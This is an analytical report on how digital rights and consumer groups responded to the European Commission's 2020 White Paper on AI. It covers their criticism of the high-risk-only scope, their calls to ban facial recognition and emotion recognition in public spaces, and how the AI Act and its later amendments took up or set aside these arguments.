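# Civil society and consumer group responses to the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI

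## The White Paper, the consultation and the groups that answered

On 19 February 2020 the European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws, published a White Paper on artificial intelligence. An EU white paper sets out policy options before a law is proposed. The Commission invited public comments on this one until 14 June 2020. Digital rights and consumer groups, including European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), used the consultation to argue that Europe needed binding rules on AI and that the Commission's planned rules were too narrow. The Commission made a formal proposal in April 2021, which became the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

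### What the Commission proposed

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) has two halves. The first, "ecosystem of excellence", is industrial policy. The Commission estimated that about €3.2 billion was invested in AI in Europe in 2016, against €12.1 billion in North America, and it wanted to attract more than €20 billion a year over the next decade. It listed six actions to get there, including new research and testing centres, a €100 million pilot fund for innovative AI firms, a partnership with industry, and a programme to help public bodies buy AI systems. The Commission was keen for hospitals, transport services and public administrations to "rapidly begin to deploy" products that rely on AI.

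The second half, the "ecosystem of trust", eventually became the AI Act. The Commission started from the view that European law already covered AI in principle, since the rules on data protection, discrimination and consumer rights apply whether or not a computer made the decision. But those rules are hard to enforce when nobody can tell how a system reached its output, because both the person harmed and the regulator will struggle to prove that anyone broke them. The Commission also worried that member states would each make their own rules. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had already called for a five-level scheme, from no regulation for the most harmless systems to a ban on the most dangerous.

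The Commission chose a risk-based approach, in which legal duties depend on how much harm a system could do, but with only two levels: high-risk and everything else. An application would normally be high-risk only if it met both of these criteria:

1. It operates in a sector where, given the activities typical of that sector, "significant risks can be expected to occur". The law would list these sectors exhaustively, and the EU would review the list from time to time. The Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, which could include asylum, border control, the courts, social security and employment services.
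2. People use it in that sector "in such a manner that significant risks are likely to arise". The yardstick here could be the effect on those concerned: legal or similarly significant effects on their rights, a risk of injury, death or significant damage, or effects that they cannot reasonably avoid.

The Commission illustrated the second criterion with a hospital's appointment-scheduling system. Healthcare may well be a high-risk sector, but a flaw in that system will not normally endanger anyone enough to justify legislation, so the rules would not cover it. They would also not cover a system in a sector missing from the list, however serious its effects, and the groups objected to this in particular.

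As an exception, some uses would count as high-risk whatever the sector. The Commission's two examples were the use of AI in recruitment and other situations affecting workers' rights, and its use for remote biometric identification and "other intrusive surveillance technologies". The Commission defined remote biometric identification as identifying several people at a distance, in a public space and on an ongoing basis, by checking their faces or other bodily features against a database. It distinguished this from authentication, in which, for example, an airport gate compares a traveller's face with their passport photo. It added that it might consider further uses that affect consumers' rights.

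An exception of this kind puts a use under the high-risk rules but doesn't forbid it. A leaked earlier draft had suggested a temporary ban on facial recognition. The published text instead proposed "a broad European debate" about the circumstances, if any, that might justify its use in public places.

Providers and users of high-risk applications would face binding requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight, with extra requirements for remote biometric identification. An assessment before the product reached the market would check compliance with at least some of these requirements. Other applications would remain subject only to existing EU law, but companies could earn a quality label for them by voluntarily accepting either the high-risk requirements or a similar set written for the label. Once a company had joined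 the label scheme, the requirements would be binding.

### The consultation

The White Paper gave 19 May 2020 as the closing date for the consultation, and the European Commission later moved it to 14 June. Anyone inside or outside the EU could answer, in any EU language. According to the Commission's results page, the online questionnaire had three parts: support for the development and uptake of AI, options for regulation, and safety and liability. Respondents could also attach a position paper.

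Respondents answered most of the questions with a tick or a score. The best account of filling in the form is EDRi's *Public consultation on the “White Paper on Artificial Intelligence”*, a guide for members of the public. Every written answer had a limit of 500 characters, or roughly 80 words of English. The form also branched, which affects how the results should be read. One question asked whether new compulsory requirements should cover only high-risk applications. Respondents who ticked "yes" got a follow-up question on whether the two-part test was a good one. Those who ticked "other", as EDRi did, got a 500-character box. Those who ticked "no", rejecting the high-risk limit outright, never saw the question about the test and had no space at that point to explain why.

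The Commission counted 1,215 contributions in its final report on the consultation. Citizens sent 406 of them (33.4%) and businesses 352 (29.0%). Civil society sent 160 (13.2%), of which 129 came from non-governmental organisations, 22 from trade unions and 9 from consumer organisations (0.7% of all contributions). Businesses therefore outnumbered all of civil society by more than two to one. The other 297 contributions (24.4%) came from academic institutions, public authorities and others. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) mentions comments from more than 1,250 stakeholders, presumably because it includes written input that arrived outside the questionnaire.

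These percentages describe only those who responded to the consultation, so they are no guide to what Europeans thought. Respondents selected themselves, which favours those with a stake in the outcome or with staff paid to follow EU policy. A pollster would instead draw a sample that resembles the population and correct for the groups it missed. The percentages also give each response equal weight, so BEUC, which represents dozens of national consumer associations, counts the same as a private individual. *Commission: Interim Report on Consultation of AI White Paper* (Wahl, 2020) reports that 90% of participants feared violations of fundamental rights, which does not mean that nine in ten Europeans did.

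The written material is more useful, because an argument can be judged on its merits however many people made it. The Commission hired outside consultants to review it. Their *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) analysed 6,667 free-text answers to 18 questions and screened 408 position papers. That is about 370 answers per question, so roughly seven in ten respondents left a typical free-text question blank. Respondents who wanted to argue at length had to submit a position paper.

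### The four groups and how far they worked together

EDRi, a Brussels-based network of digital rights organisations, submitted its answer on 4 June 2020 (EDRi, *Can the EU make AI “trustworthy”?*, 2020) and published a longer set of recommendations the same day. It argued for a rights-based approach, which starts with whether a use of AI is compatible with fundamental rights at all and requires whoever builds or uses the system to show that it is.

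Access Now, an international organisation that campaigns for digital rights, helped with EDRi's response and also sent its own, which EDRi linked to in its announcement of 4 June. The journalist Samuel Stolton, reporting on the deadline ten days later, highlighted the renewed call for outright bans in Access Now's submission.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit research and advocacy organisation in Berlin, studies automated decision-making (ADM) systems, which make or prepare decisions about people. It prefers that term to "AI" because a crude scoring formula can deprive someone of a welfare payment just as a neural network can. It also responded within the consultation period.

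BEUC (Bureau Européen des Unions de Consommateurs) is the umbrella body for national consumer organisations. It approached the White Paper from consumer law and focused more on private companies than on police forces. It answered the 2020 consultation and returned to the subject in October 2021, when there was a bill to discuss, with *Regulating AI to Protect the Consumer* (2021).

Two of the four groups, Access Now and BEUC, had already spent two years in the Commission's policy process when they told it that its plan fell short. Both had seats on the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a 52-member body that the Commission set up in 2018 to advise it on its AI strategy. The White Paper built on the seven requirements, from human oversight to accountability, in the group's ethics guidelines of April 2019.

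The groups also talked to each other. *Recommendations for a Fundamental Rights-based Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Chander, 2020), which EDRi published alongside its answer, thanks 28 organisations for helping to prepare it. It names ten as instrumental, including Access Now, Privacy International, Article 19 and Poland's Panoptykon Foundation. AlgorithmWatch and BEUC are not among the ten, though AlgorithmWatch made some joint demands with Access Now. Renda and colleagues described the replies from NGOs as partly coordinated.

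EDRi extended the coordination beyond organisations with a guide for people answering as individuals, whom the Commission counted as citizens. EDRi said the form would take 10 to 30 minutes and suggested both scores and wording. For example, it recommended the lowest score, 1 out of 5, for promoting AI in the public sector. On the list of concerns about AI, EDRi reported giving a 5 to everything except inaccuracy, which got a 4. Its reasons were that a more accurate surveillance system is still a surveillance system, and that companies may use the accuracy problem to justify collecting more data. Some of the 406 citizens' replies may therefore repeat EDRi's position, but the headline totals don't show how many.

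Coordinating responses is not improper. Interest groups of every kind do it, and trade associations exist largely for that purpose. But it does make agreement between the groups involved less significant. If EDRi and Access Now make the same criticism, that is close to one opinion, since Access Now helped to write EDRi's paper. Agreement between EDRi and BEUC is better evidence that a criticism holds from more than one starting point.

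### From White Paper to AI Act

The Commission presented its bill on 21 April 2021. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) ties the bill directly to the White Paper, as the means of building the "ecosystem of trust". The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, adopted the law in June 2024. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) set four dates between February 2025 and August 2027 for its provisions to start applying.

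The EU then postponed most of the high-risk rules. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position, already agreed with the Council, on 16 June 2026. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) took effect on 27 July, six days before those rules would have started to apply. The lawmakers justified the delay by saying that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up authorities and assessment procedures, which made compliance more of a burden than they had expected.

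| Rules | Date in the 2024 text | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | unchanged, but generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
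| New bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems defined by their use, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, the bans apply, including the two new ones. So do the transparency duties, which the law firm COBALT, in *Digital omnibus on AI*, warns companies not to overlook amid the talk of delay. The high-risk requirements, which were the core of the White Paper, do not apply yet. The first of them will start nearly eight years after the Commission suggested them. Even then, they will generally not apply to a high-risk system already on the market until its design changes significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public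 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

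## The objection that rules for high-risk AI alone are too narrow

### AI uptake as a goal in itself

The complaint about the White Paper's scope began with the Commission's motives. The Commission wanted AI to be trustworthy largely because distrust was slowing its adoption. Access Now (2020) called this "a complete reversal of priorities", arguing that the EU had decided it wanted more AI and would reduce the risks as far as that goal required. Access Now wanted the EU to protect people's rights first, and then to promote only those uses of AI that respected them and had shown a benefit. It also said that AI is sometimes the wrong tool, and that public bodies should compare AI products with other solutions before buying anything.

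AlgorithmWatch (2020) made the same complaint in nearly the same words, but it cited Access Now, so the two should be counted as one criticism. EDRi's *European Commission Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* is blunter. It gave 1 out of 5 to AI in the public sector, a score EDRi also recommended to individuals, and 1 to the partnership with industry. But it gave 5 to skills, research and cooperation with member states, which are also in the industrial half of the White Paper. BEUC (2020) did not make this complaint. It described both halves of the White Paper as well-grounded and criticised only the details of the regulation.

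Homo Digitalis (2020), a Greek member of EDRi, asked the Commission to stop calling AI "trustworthy". It argued that people ride in lifts because they trust the certificates, inspections and maintenance rules that the law requires, not the hydraulics. The Commission could have used the same comparison, since strict rules produce trust and trust brings customers. The critics disagreed with the Commission about uses of AI that would sell well and still do harm. They wanted the law to ban some of these uses and the remaining rules to cover much more than a short list of sectors.

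### Rights first

EDRi and Access Now wanted developers to justify a system before anyone sorted it by risk. In EDRi's recommendations, Chander proposed criteria that a system would have to meet to be legal: a specific purpose, supporting scientific and policy evidence, and democratic oversight if the system operates in the public sphere. In its questionnaire answers, EDRi added that small companies should get no exemption, citing Clearview AI, a small American facial recognition company.

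On this view, the split between high-risk and other AI looks like a loophole, because a company whose product counts as low-risk avoids the new scrutiny altogether. Chander thought sectors were an especially bad way to decide which AI is high-risk, because companies reuse software from one sector in another, and harm depends on what people use a system for.

The repurposing argument holds when software leaves a listed sector for an unlisted one, or when a harmful new use appears in a sector that the EU has not yet added. It is weaker when software moves into a listed sector, because the Commission's test applied to each use in its sector. A shop's customer-scoring software, for example, could have become high-risk as soon as a welfare office used it to judge claims.

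Access Now proposed that lawmakers first ban applications whose problems no safeguard can fix. Every other application would then be assessed for its effects on human rights, and the findings would determine the safeguards. Risk levels would come in only at the end, as "a secondary mechanism". Access Now based this proposal on experience with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The GDPR requires an impact assessment only where data processing is likely to pose a high risk, and the organisation that wants to process the data makes that judgement. It can therefore avoid the assessment by examining the risks only superficially.

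EDRi and Access Now were less hostile to grading AI systems by risk than their language suggests. Chander also wanted regulation to rest on an assessment of "levels of harm". The two groups objected to sorting systems into high and low risk before anyone had examined them. The drawback of their approach is that every developer, even of a spam filter, has to produce some kind of assessment. Access Now answered that an assessment may simply conclude that there is no risk to mitigate.

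### A finer scale of risk

BEUC and AlgorithmWatch accepted that duties should depend on risk, but thought that the Commission had built the scale badly.

BEUC called the definition of high-risk AI tautological because both parts of the test rest on "significant risks". This criticism is fair for the sector criterion, since the Commission gave examples of high-risk sectors but no standard for judging them. It is less fair for the use criterion, where the Commission did provide a standard.

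BEUC's objection to defining high risk by sector was stronger. It saw no reason to treat companies in different sectors differently if they made the same kind of decision with the same technique and a biased algorithm harmed the customers of both. It also feared that consumers would assume anything outside the listed sectors was safe. Its examples of products that would escape the rules included home assistants, social media feeds, music streaming, financial services, smart cars and delivery drones. The last two are odd examples, because the Commission had given transport as an example of a high-risk sector.

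BEUC proposed that every algorithmic system should carry some basic duties, such as transparency, and that the duties should grow with the potential for harm. It took the idea from the five-level scheme of Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which applies regardless of sector, but BEUC's version is stricter for the lowest-risk systems because it doesn't exempt them from the basic duties. To assess a system's potential for harm, BEUC would consider its sector, data, type of model, testing methods and business model, among other factors.

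AlgorithmWatch suggested three criteria for deciding whether a system has a significant impact:

- its potential effect on people's life chances and their participation in society, which is greater for recruitment software than for traffic lights
- the number of people whom a decision affects
- whether the decision rests on correlation or on causation, with correlation the greater worry

Access Now adopted the same criteria in its submission. The criteria are easier to use than BEUC's long list of factors, but AlgorithmWatch set no thresholds and didn't explain how to weigh one criterion against another. The third criterion would probably not distinguish between many systems, since most machine learning works by finding correlations.

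The mildest proposal came from Global Partners Digital, a company that works on human rights online. Its *European Commission White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) supported a high-risk category and accepted the sector test, provided that any use that could significantly interfere with someone's human rights always counted as high-risk. The company also wanted any label for other AI to be mandatory, which would have created a basic duty roughly like the one BEUC had in mind.

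Homo Digitalis's position is less clear. In its position paper, it wanted "high-risk" to include situations where people's lack of alternatives makes a violation of their rights especially likely. It took this criterion from a recommendation by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and thought the Commission had left it out, although the Commission had a similar criterion covering effects that people cannot reasonably avoid. In its questionnaire answers, Homo Digitalis called for a ban on high-risk applications. If "high-risk" means the same in both documents, the ban would cover a great many public services that use AI, which is probably more than Homo Digitalis intended.

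### What counts as AI

The groups disagreed about how a law on AI should define it. Chander wanted a narrow definition that would leave out "mundane and simplistic applications". BEUC preferred AlgorithmWatch's term, automated decision-making (ADM), which it took to cover the whole process from collecting the data to reaching the decision. It complained that the Commission's short description of AI, as a combination of data, algorithms and computing power, could apply to almost any software, and that companies would exploit the vagueness to argue that their own products were not AI.

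EDRi's preference is consistent with its other demands. If every AI system needs an assessment, the definition of AI determines who has to do one, whereas the Commission's plan used the risk test to determine this. But "simplistic" might well describe the crude scoring formulas that AlgorithmWatch had in mind, which the term ADM covers.

Renda and colleagues examined what the position papers said about the definition of AI by the Commission's High-Level Expert Group. Of the 408 papers, at least 37 called it too broad and at least 27 too narrow. At least 24 of those calling it too broad came from business. Among NGOs, at least eight thought it too narrow and only four too broad, so EDRi's preference for a narrow definition was not typical of NGOs.

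The AI Act ended up closer to EDRi's position on this point. It covers systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, and its recitals exclude software that only follows rules written entirely by people.

### Four systems under the different schemes

AlgorithmWatch said that VioGén and Ghostwriter "would most likely fall between the cracks" because they did not meet the sector criterion. Spanish police use VioGén to forecast gender-based violence and judge how much protection a woman needs, and Ghostwriter detects exam fraud. The table adds two of BEUC's concerns, credit scores and home assistants. Neither group rated these four systems, so the entries under their names are inferences from their criteria.

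| System | The Commission's 2020 test | AlgorithmWatch's criteria | BEUC's scale | Annex III of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén | Use qualifies; sector only if the list included the police | Very large effect; people who report violence; correlation | Near the top | High-risk, as a system that assesses someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime |
| Ghostwriter | Use probably qualifies; sector only if the list included education | Large effect if it wrongly accuses a student; many students; correlation | Upper half | High-risk if it detects cheating during tests |
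| Credit score | Use qualifies; sector only if the list included finance | Large effect; millions of people; correlation | Upper half | High-risk, with an exception for detecting financial fraud |
| Home assistant | Neither criterion met in ordinary use | Small effect; millions of people; correlation | Basic duties, and more if it tracks or steers purchases | Not listed in ordinary use, though a separate transparency duty can apply |

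AlgorithmWatch's claim is overstated in the case of VioGén. The Commission left the police out of its public-sector examples, but these were only examples, and policing is clearly a sector where significant risks can be expected. A legislator who applied the criterion in good faith would have listed policing.

Ghostwriter is the better example. Education was not among the Commission's examples either, and it is harder to argue that schools typically pose significant risks. The exceptions for recruitment, workers' rights and intrusive surveillance would not have covered Ghostwriter unless someone read "surveillance" very broadly.

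Credit scoring is arguably a good example of what rules for high-risk AI alone could miss. BEUC described lenders who combine financial records with where people live, what they buy and what they look at online. The resulting score can decide whether someone gets a loan, yet finance was not among the Commission's examples of high-risk sectors. The rules would have covered credit scores only if the final list included finance or if there were a further exception for consumer rights, which the Commission mentioned only as a possibility.

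The groups would treat a home assistant differently. It scores high on two of AlgorithmWatch's criteria and low on life chances, so the result depends on how the criteria are weighted, which AlgorithmWatch didn't specify. BEUC would require at least transparency, and possibly more, because a device that takes voice commands can also monitor its owner and influence what they buy. EDRi and Access Now would want the manufacturer to assess the device's effects on rights before selling it.

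Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, covers VioGén, Ghostwriter and credit scores, with two qualifications. The entry on cheating refers to behaviour "during tests", so it less clearly covers software that checks essays written at home. A system must also meet the Act's definition of AI, and a risk score that officials calculate from a hand-written formula may not meet it. The dispute over definitions therefore still matters for the kind of system that AlgorithmWatch worried about.

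### The case for a narrow scope

The Commission's reasons for limiting its proposed rules to high-risk AI included legal certainty and proportionality. With a closed list, a company knows whether the rules apply before it spends money on development. Neither a case-by-case assessment of rights nor BEUC's long list of factors can provide that certainty. It also makes little sense to demand the same paperwork for a system that recommends playlists as for one that makes medical diagnoses.

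According to the Commission's final report on the consultation, 42.5% of respondents wanted new compulsory requirements only for high-risk applications, while 30.6% doubted that limit. Among business respondents, 54.6% supported the limit. The Commission also reported that 59% backed its definition of high-risk, but it asked only those who had already accepted the limit, and only 449 answered. That 59% is about 265 respondents, or 22% of the 1,215 contributions.

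The position papers are less favourable to the Commission. Renda and colleagues found that at least 74 of 408 papers (18%) called the definition of high-risk unclear or in need of improvement. The number may be higher, because the researchers recorded no more than three main arguments per paper. All types of respondent made this complaint, though some thought the definition too broad and others too narrow. At least 19 papers called the two-part test inadequate, and at least six recommended the German five-level scale.

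At least five business associations and large companies also opposed using sectors in the test for high-risk AI and preferred to judge each use in context. But two of the three small and medium-sized companies that discussed the test wanted to keep sectors, perhaps because they could apply such a rule without a legal department.

The remaining argument was cost. The US Chamber of Commerce warned that approval procedures would be a bottleneck, and that small companies would avoid high-risk areas or take their products abroad. Only 46 papers, or 11%, mentioned compliance costs in general.

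Renda and colleagues estimated that meeting the White Paper's five requirements would cost €29,277 for a system that costs €170,000 to develop, or 17% of the development cost. The largest items were robustness and accuracy (€10,733) and human oversight (€7,764). The researchers expected the extra cost to fall to €18,629 by 2025 because companies would do some of this work anyway and get better at the rest. The European Commission estimated lower costs in its 2021 impact assessment. It assumed that companies already test whether their products work, and it treated human oversight as a running cost for the user.

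| Estimate for 2025 | Extra cost per €170,000 system | EU total if the rules cover all AI | EU total if they cover only high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renda and colleagues | €18,629 | €3.5 billion to €7.3 billion | €347 million to €726 million |
| European Commission | €6,000 to €7,000 | about €3 billion at most | €100 million to €500 million |

These figures exclude certification, which Renda and colleagues estimate would add €16,800 to €23,000 for each system that needs checking by an outside body.

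The gap between the totals is of limited use because it depends on assumptions about how many systems are high-risk and what the rest would have to do. High-risk rules cost less because Renda and colleagues assumed that 10% of systems would be high-risk, and the Commission assumed 5% to 15%. The totals for all AI are also based on a music app having to meet the same requirements as a medical device. BEUC had proposed light duties for most systems, and neither total estimates the cost of that.

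### What the Commission chose and what became law

In the 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission compared five options:

1. a voluntary label (option 1)
2. separate rules for particular uses as problems arose (option 2)
3. mandatory requirements for high-risk AI (option 3)
4. the same requirements, with voluntary codes of conduct for other AI (option 3+)
5. mandatory requirements for all AI (option 4)

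The Commission chose option 3+. It thought that covering all AI would also raise trust in many applications where more trust would make little difference, and that targeted rules would keep compliance costs down, avoiding higher prices that might slow uptake. Access Now's complaint still has some force, because uptake remained one of the Commission's measures for comparing its options. But the first specific objective the Commission listed was that AI systems should be safe and respect fundamental rights.

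Option 3+ came closest to BEUC's graduated scale because it included transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes outside the high-risk class. The Commission considered but rejected similar duties for profiling, micro-targeting and automated decisions that affect people. The option therefore left out much of the everyday commercial AI that BEUC had wanted the rules to cover.

The AI Act follows the same plan, with roughly four classes:

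- **Prohibited practices**, which nobody may sell or use.
- **High-risk systems**, which are either the uses in Annex III or AI in certain products, such as medical devices, that already need an independent safety check.
- **Systems with transparency duties**, such as chatbots and generators of deepfakes.
- **Everything else**, for which the Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct.

Legislators added separate duties for general-purpose AI models during the negotiations.

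The AI Act dropped the White Paper's two-part test, so a use listed in Annex III can be high-risk without anyone having to show that its whole sector is dangerous. Sectors still matter, though less, because Annex III groups its uses under eight headings, such as education, employment and law enforcement, and the Commission can add new uses on its own authority only under those headings. Adding a harmful use in any other area requires the European Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

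When the Commission considers an addition, it must weigh how many people the system could harm and whether they can realistically opt out. The number of people was one of AlgorithmWatch's criteria, and the ability to opt out resembles Homo Digitalis's point about alternatives. The factors do not include correlation and causation.

Legislators also added an exemption for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The company that sells the system makes the first judgement about its risk and must document its reasons if it claims the exemption. This is very close to the GDPR loophole that Access Now warned about in 2020. Systems that profile people, including those that produce credit scores, cannot use the exemption.

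## The call to ban facial recognition in public spaces and other uses

### The moratorium in the leaked draft

In January 2020, a month before the White Paper came out, news outlets obtained a draft in which the Commission considered temporarily banning facial recognition in public spaces. The ban would have applied to public bodies and private companies for a fixed period, "e.g. 3–5 years", according to Eurasia Review's *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI 'White Paper'*. The Commission would have used the time to work out how to assess the technology's effects and manage its risks.

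The published White Paper proposed a public debate instead of a ban. The law firm Mayer Brown (2020) noted that various stakeholders had objected to the ban as soon as the draft leaked. Their objections may not have been decisive, because the Commission seems to have had its own doubts. In *European Union Contemplates Banning Facial Recognition For Three To Five Years*, Samsel (2020) reported that the EU's leadership considered a ban a "far-reaching measure" that could stifle the technology.

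AlgorithmWatch and Diego Naranjo, EDRi's head of policy, both regretted the change. Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition* quotes Naranjo's warning against deploying such systems "without fully understanding their impacts". That is an argument for a moratorium, since understanding can improve, but three months later EDRi was arguing that better understanding would make no difference.

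### The argument for a permanent ban

Jakubowska and Naranjo (2020), in *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance*, set out EDRi's case. Biometric mass surveillance is the campaigners' term for the untargeted capture or processing of biometric data, such as images of faces, in publicly accessible spaces. They counted at least 15 European countries, 12 of them in the EU, that had experimented with it. Their argument has five steps:

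1. A camera that identifies passers-by processes the biometric data of everyone in view, including people whom nobody suspects of anything. These people can't freely consent, because they need to use streets, stations and hospitals.
2. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows an interference with rights such as privacy only if it has a basis in law, is necessary for a legitimate aim and is proportionate to that aim.
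3. Untargeted processing is never necessary or proportionate, because it is never the least intrusive option.
4. It also violates the "essence" of privacy and other rights, a core that no aim can justify breaching.
5. Safeguards therefore can't make it lawful, and the EU should ban it.

The Ampère high school in Marseille illustrates the third step. In 2019 the regional authority wanted to use facial recognition at the school's entrance for a year, to keep out intruders and shorten queues. France's data protection authority pointed out that identity badges would achieve this less intrusively. The consent of pupils and parents was not enough for the trial to go ahead, since pupils are hardly free to refuse a public authority. Jakubowska and Naranjo also described a Polish school where pupils could refuse a biometric check at lunchtime, but then had to wait until their 600 schoolmates had collected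 their food.

A school can check badges at the gate instead of using facial recognition, but police looking for an abducted child in a crowded station may have no other method that is as fast. The school example therefore doesn't show that untargeted processing is *never* the least intrusive option.

The fourth step would rule out even the search for the child. It relies on *Schrems*, a 2015 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that giving authorities general access to the content of communications compromises the essence of privacy. Jakubowska and Naranjo extended this reasoning from people's messages to their movements and activities. But in 2014 the same court had found that a law requiring companies to store data about everyone's communications, but not their content, left the essence of privacy intact. A system that logs where everyone goes may reveal as much as their messages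 would. One that checks faces against a short watchlist and deletes those that don't match reveals much less, so the case against watchlists depends mostly on proportionality.

Jakubowska and Naranjo wanted safeguards for targeted police use of biometrics: a clear law, reasonable suspicion of a serious crime or threat, a prior assessment, independent authorisation and notice to the people affected. Scanning a crowd can't meet the suspicion requirement, because almost nobody in the crowd is a suspect.

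AlgorithmWatch argued in a footnote that using facial recognition to watch entire populations would be unacceptable even if the technology could identify people accurately, which the group thought very unlikely. That prediction now looks wrong, since the best systems make few errors in good conditions, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Jakubowska and Naranjo also cited high error rates in police trials as evidence that the technology wasn't necessary, an argument that gets weaker as the systems improve.

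The paper is weakest in defining what the ban would cover. Jakubowska and Naranjo wanted to stop any biometric processing with the "effect or potential effect" of mass surveillance, even if nobody intended it, but almost any networked camera has that potential. They counted shopping centres, stadiums and online spaces as public. They even classed a lie detector for travellers as mass surveillance, while conceding that it didn't scan passers-by.

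### What EDRi asked governments to do

EDRi issued the call in the name of its network of 44 organisations, 28 of which took part in the consultation on the paper. The paper contains six demands. Three were for member states, one mainly concerned EU funding, and two were for the Commission:

- **Member states** should halt all biometric processing that could amount to mass surveillance in public spaces, disclose existing and planned deployments, and drop any legislation that would permit them. Laws should allow only targeted identity checks.
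- **EU funding** should stop for biometric programmes that could contribute to mass surveillance, including those under Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme. EU agencies that advise or support national authorities should also help to prevent abuses.
- **The Commission** should review existing EU laws on biometrics and impose an immediate and indefinite ban, by legislation and, if necessary, by taking member states to court.

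Access Now, an EDRi member, copied the six demands into its own submission, and AlgorithmWatch endorsed the call.

EDRi demanded a ban on something it already considered illegal. Jakubowska and Naranjo argued that a ban was needed because governments applied the existing rules unevenly and gave data protection authorities too little money and political support to enforce them.

### The other red lines

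Biometric surveillance was the first of several red lines, or uses that the law should forbid outright. Chander listed seven for EDRi, and Access Now's *Submission to the Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) has nearly the same seven, partly word for word. Besides biometric surveillance, they are:

- relying solely on AI to decide who gets essential public services, such as social security
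- recognising emotions, behaviour or sensitive traits, such as race or disability, in the delivery of essential services
- predictive policing
- using AI at borders or testing it on marginalised groups, such as undocumented migrants
- autonomous lethal weapons and other systems that identify targets for lethal force
- general-purpose scoring of citizens or residents

Access Now's version has a broader ban on prediction, covering any prediction of behaviour that significantly affects people and is based on their past behaviour or group membership, such as predictive policing. Taken literally, this would include credit scores, and the ban on AI at borders would include passport gates that compare a traveller's face with a photo. The entry on public services is too narrow, because an agency could avoid the ban by having an official approve every decision without reading it.

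EDRi had written 40 pages about biometrics but gave most of the other red lines a single line each. Chander acknowledged that settling them would take more research and public debate.

### Emotion recognition and flawed science

Access Now drew an eighth red line at systems that rest on flawed scientific premises, such as those that infer emotions from facial expressions or sexual orientation from photographs. It cited a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, who examined the common assumption that particular facial movements reveal particular emotions. They concluded that the science of emotion was "ill-equipped to support" companies' attempts to read feelings from faces.

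The EU had paid for such systems. Horizon 2020 spent €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, which was meant to detect lies by asking travellers 13 questions in front of a webcam and analysing their tiny facial movements. It was to be tested at the Hungarian, Greek and Latvian borders. According to Jakubowska and Naranjo, the Greek pilot involved no real travellers, and the project ended in August 2019. Access Now also objected that the Commission had refused to publish documents, including an ethics assessment, on the grounds that they were commercially valuable.

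EDRi, Access Now, BEUC and the European Data Protection Supervisor all cited Barrett's review, so their agreement on emotion recognition adds little evidence beyond it. Better evidence could overturn their objection that the technology is unreliable, unlike the objection to mass surveillance. If someone built a reliable emotion detector, Access Now would need another reason to ban it, such as privacy or the risk of manipulation.

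### Groups that wanted less than a general ban

BEUC complained that the Commission mentioned bans in the White Paper only when describing the German Data Ethics Commission's proposal. But BEUC saw a ban as a last resort and didn't ask for one on all facial recognition in public. It wanted "clear red lines" for specific purposes or situations, such as monitoring children in schools. It also wanted a prior impact assessment for every biometric system.

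BEUC's other demands reflect its focus on companies. It wants people to normally be able to enter a concert, unlock a phone or log in to their online bank account without giving biometric data, unless security requires it. People should also keep control of their data when a shop camera or interactive billboard captures them as they walk past. Companies should have to keep emotion recognition off the market until someone has shown that it isn't harmful. This condition is hard to meet because a product can work perfectly and still manipulate its users.

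The Open Society European Policy Institute, the EU policy arm of the Open Society Foundations, was closer to EDRi. Both ticked the questionnaire answer that biometric identification should "never be allowed" in publicly accessible spaces. The institute was more cautious in its written comment, where it said that the most harmful uses would "likely require an outright ban". It wanted the law to list prohibited uses and the Commission to consult the most affected groups about the list.

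In June 2020, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, supported a moratorium on automated recognition in public spaces until the EU had held a democratic debate and put safeguards in place. The EDPS wanted it to cover gait, voice, fingerprints, DNA and typing patterns as well as faces, partly because authorities can easily find new purposes for cameras they have already installed. The EDPS also thought the law should forbid some high-risk uses from the outset. A year later, the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, called for a general ban on automated recognition in public spaces.

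### The case against a ban

Some opponents of a ban argued that it would hinder police work. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had warned in 2018 that facial recognition could lead to an Orwellian society, and Jakubowska and Naranjo had quoted him as a sign that industry shared their fears. But Smith opposed the moratorium in January 2020, noting that the technology can help find missing children. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, was open to a waiting period.

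The disagreement is partly about the word "targeted". The police consider a search for one missing child targeted because they are looking for one person, while EDRi considers it untargeted because the cameras scan everyone. Both descriptions are accurate, so the choice between them depends on whether a brief automated check of thousands of strangers is a serious intrusion. EDRi's best argument for calling it serious is that the cameras will already be there when the authorities want to search for someone else.

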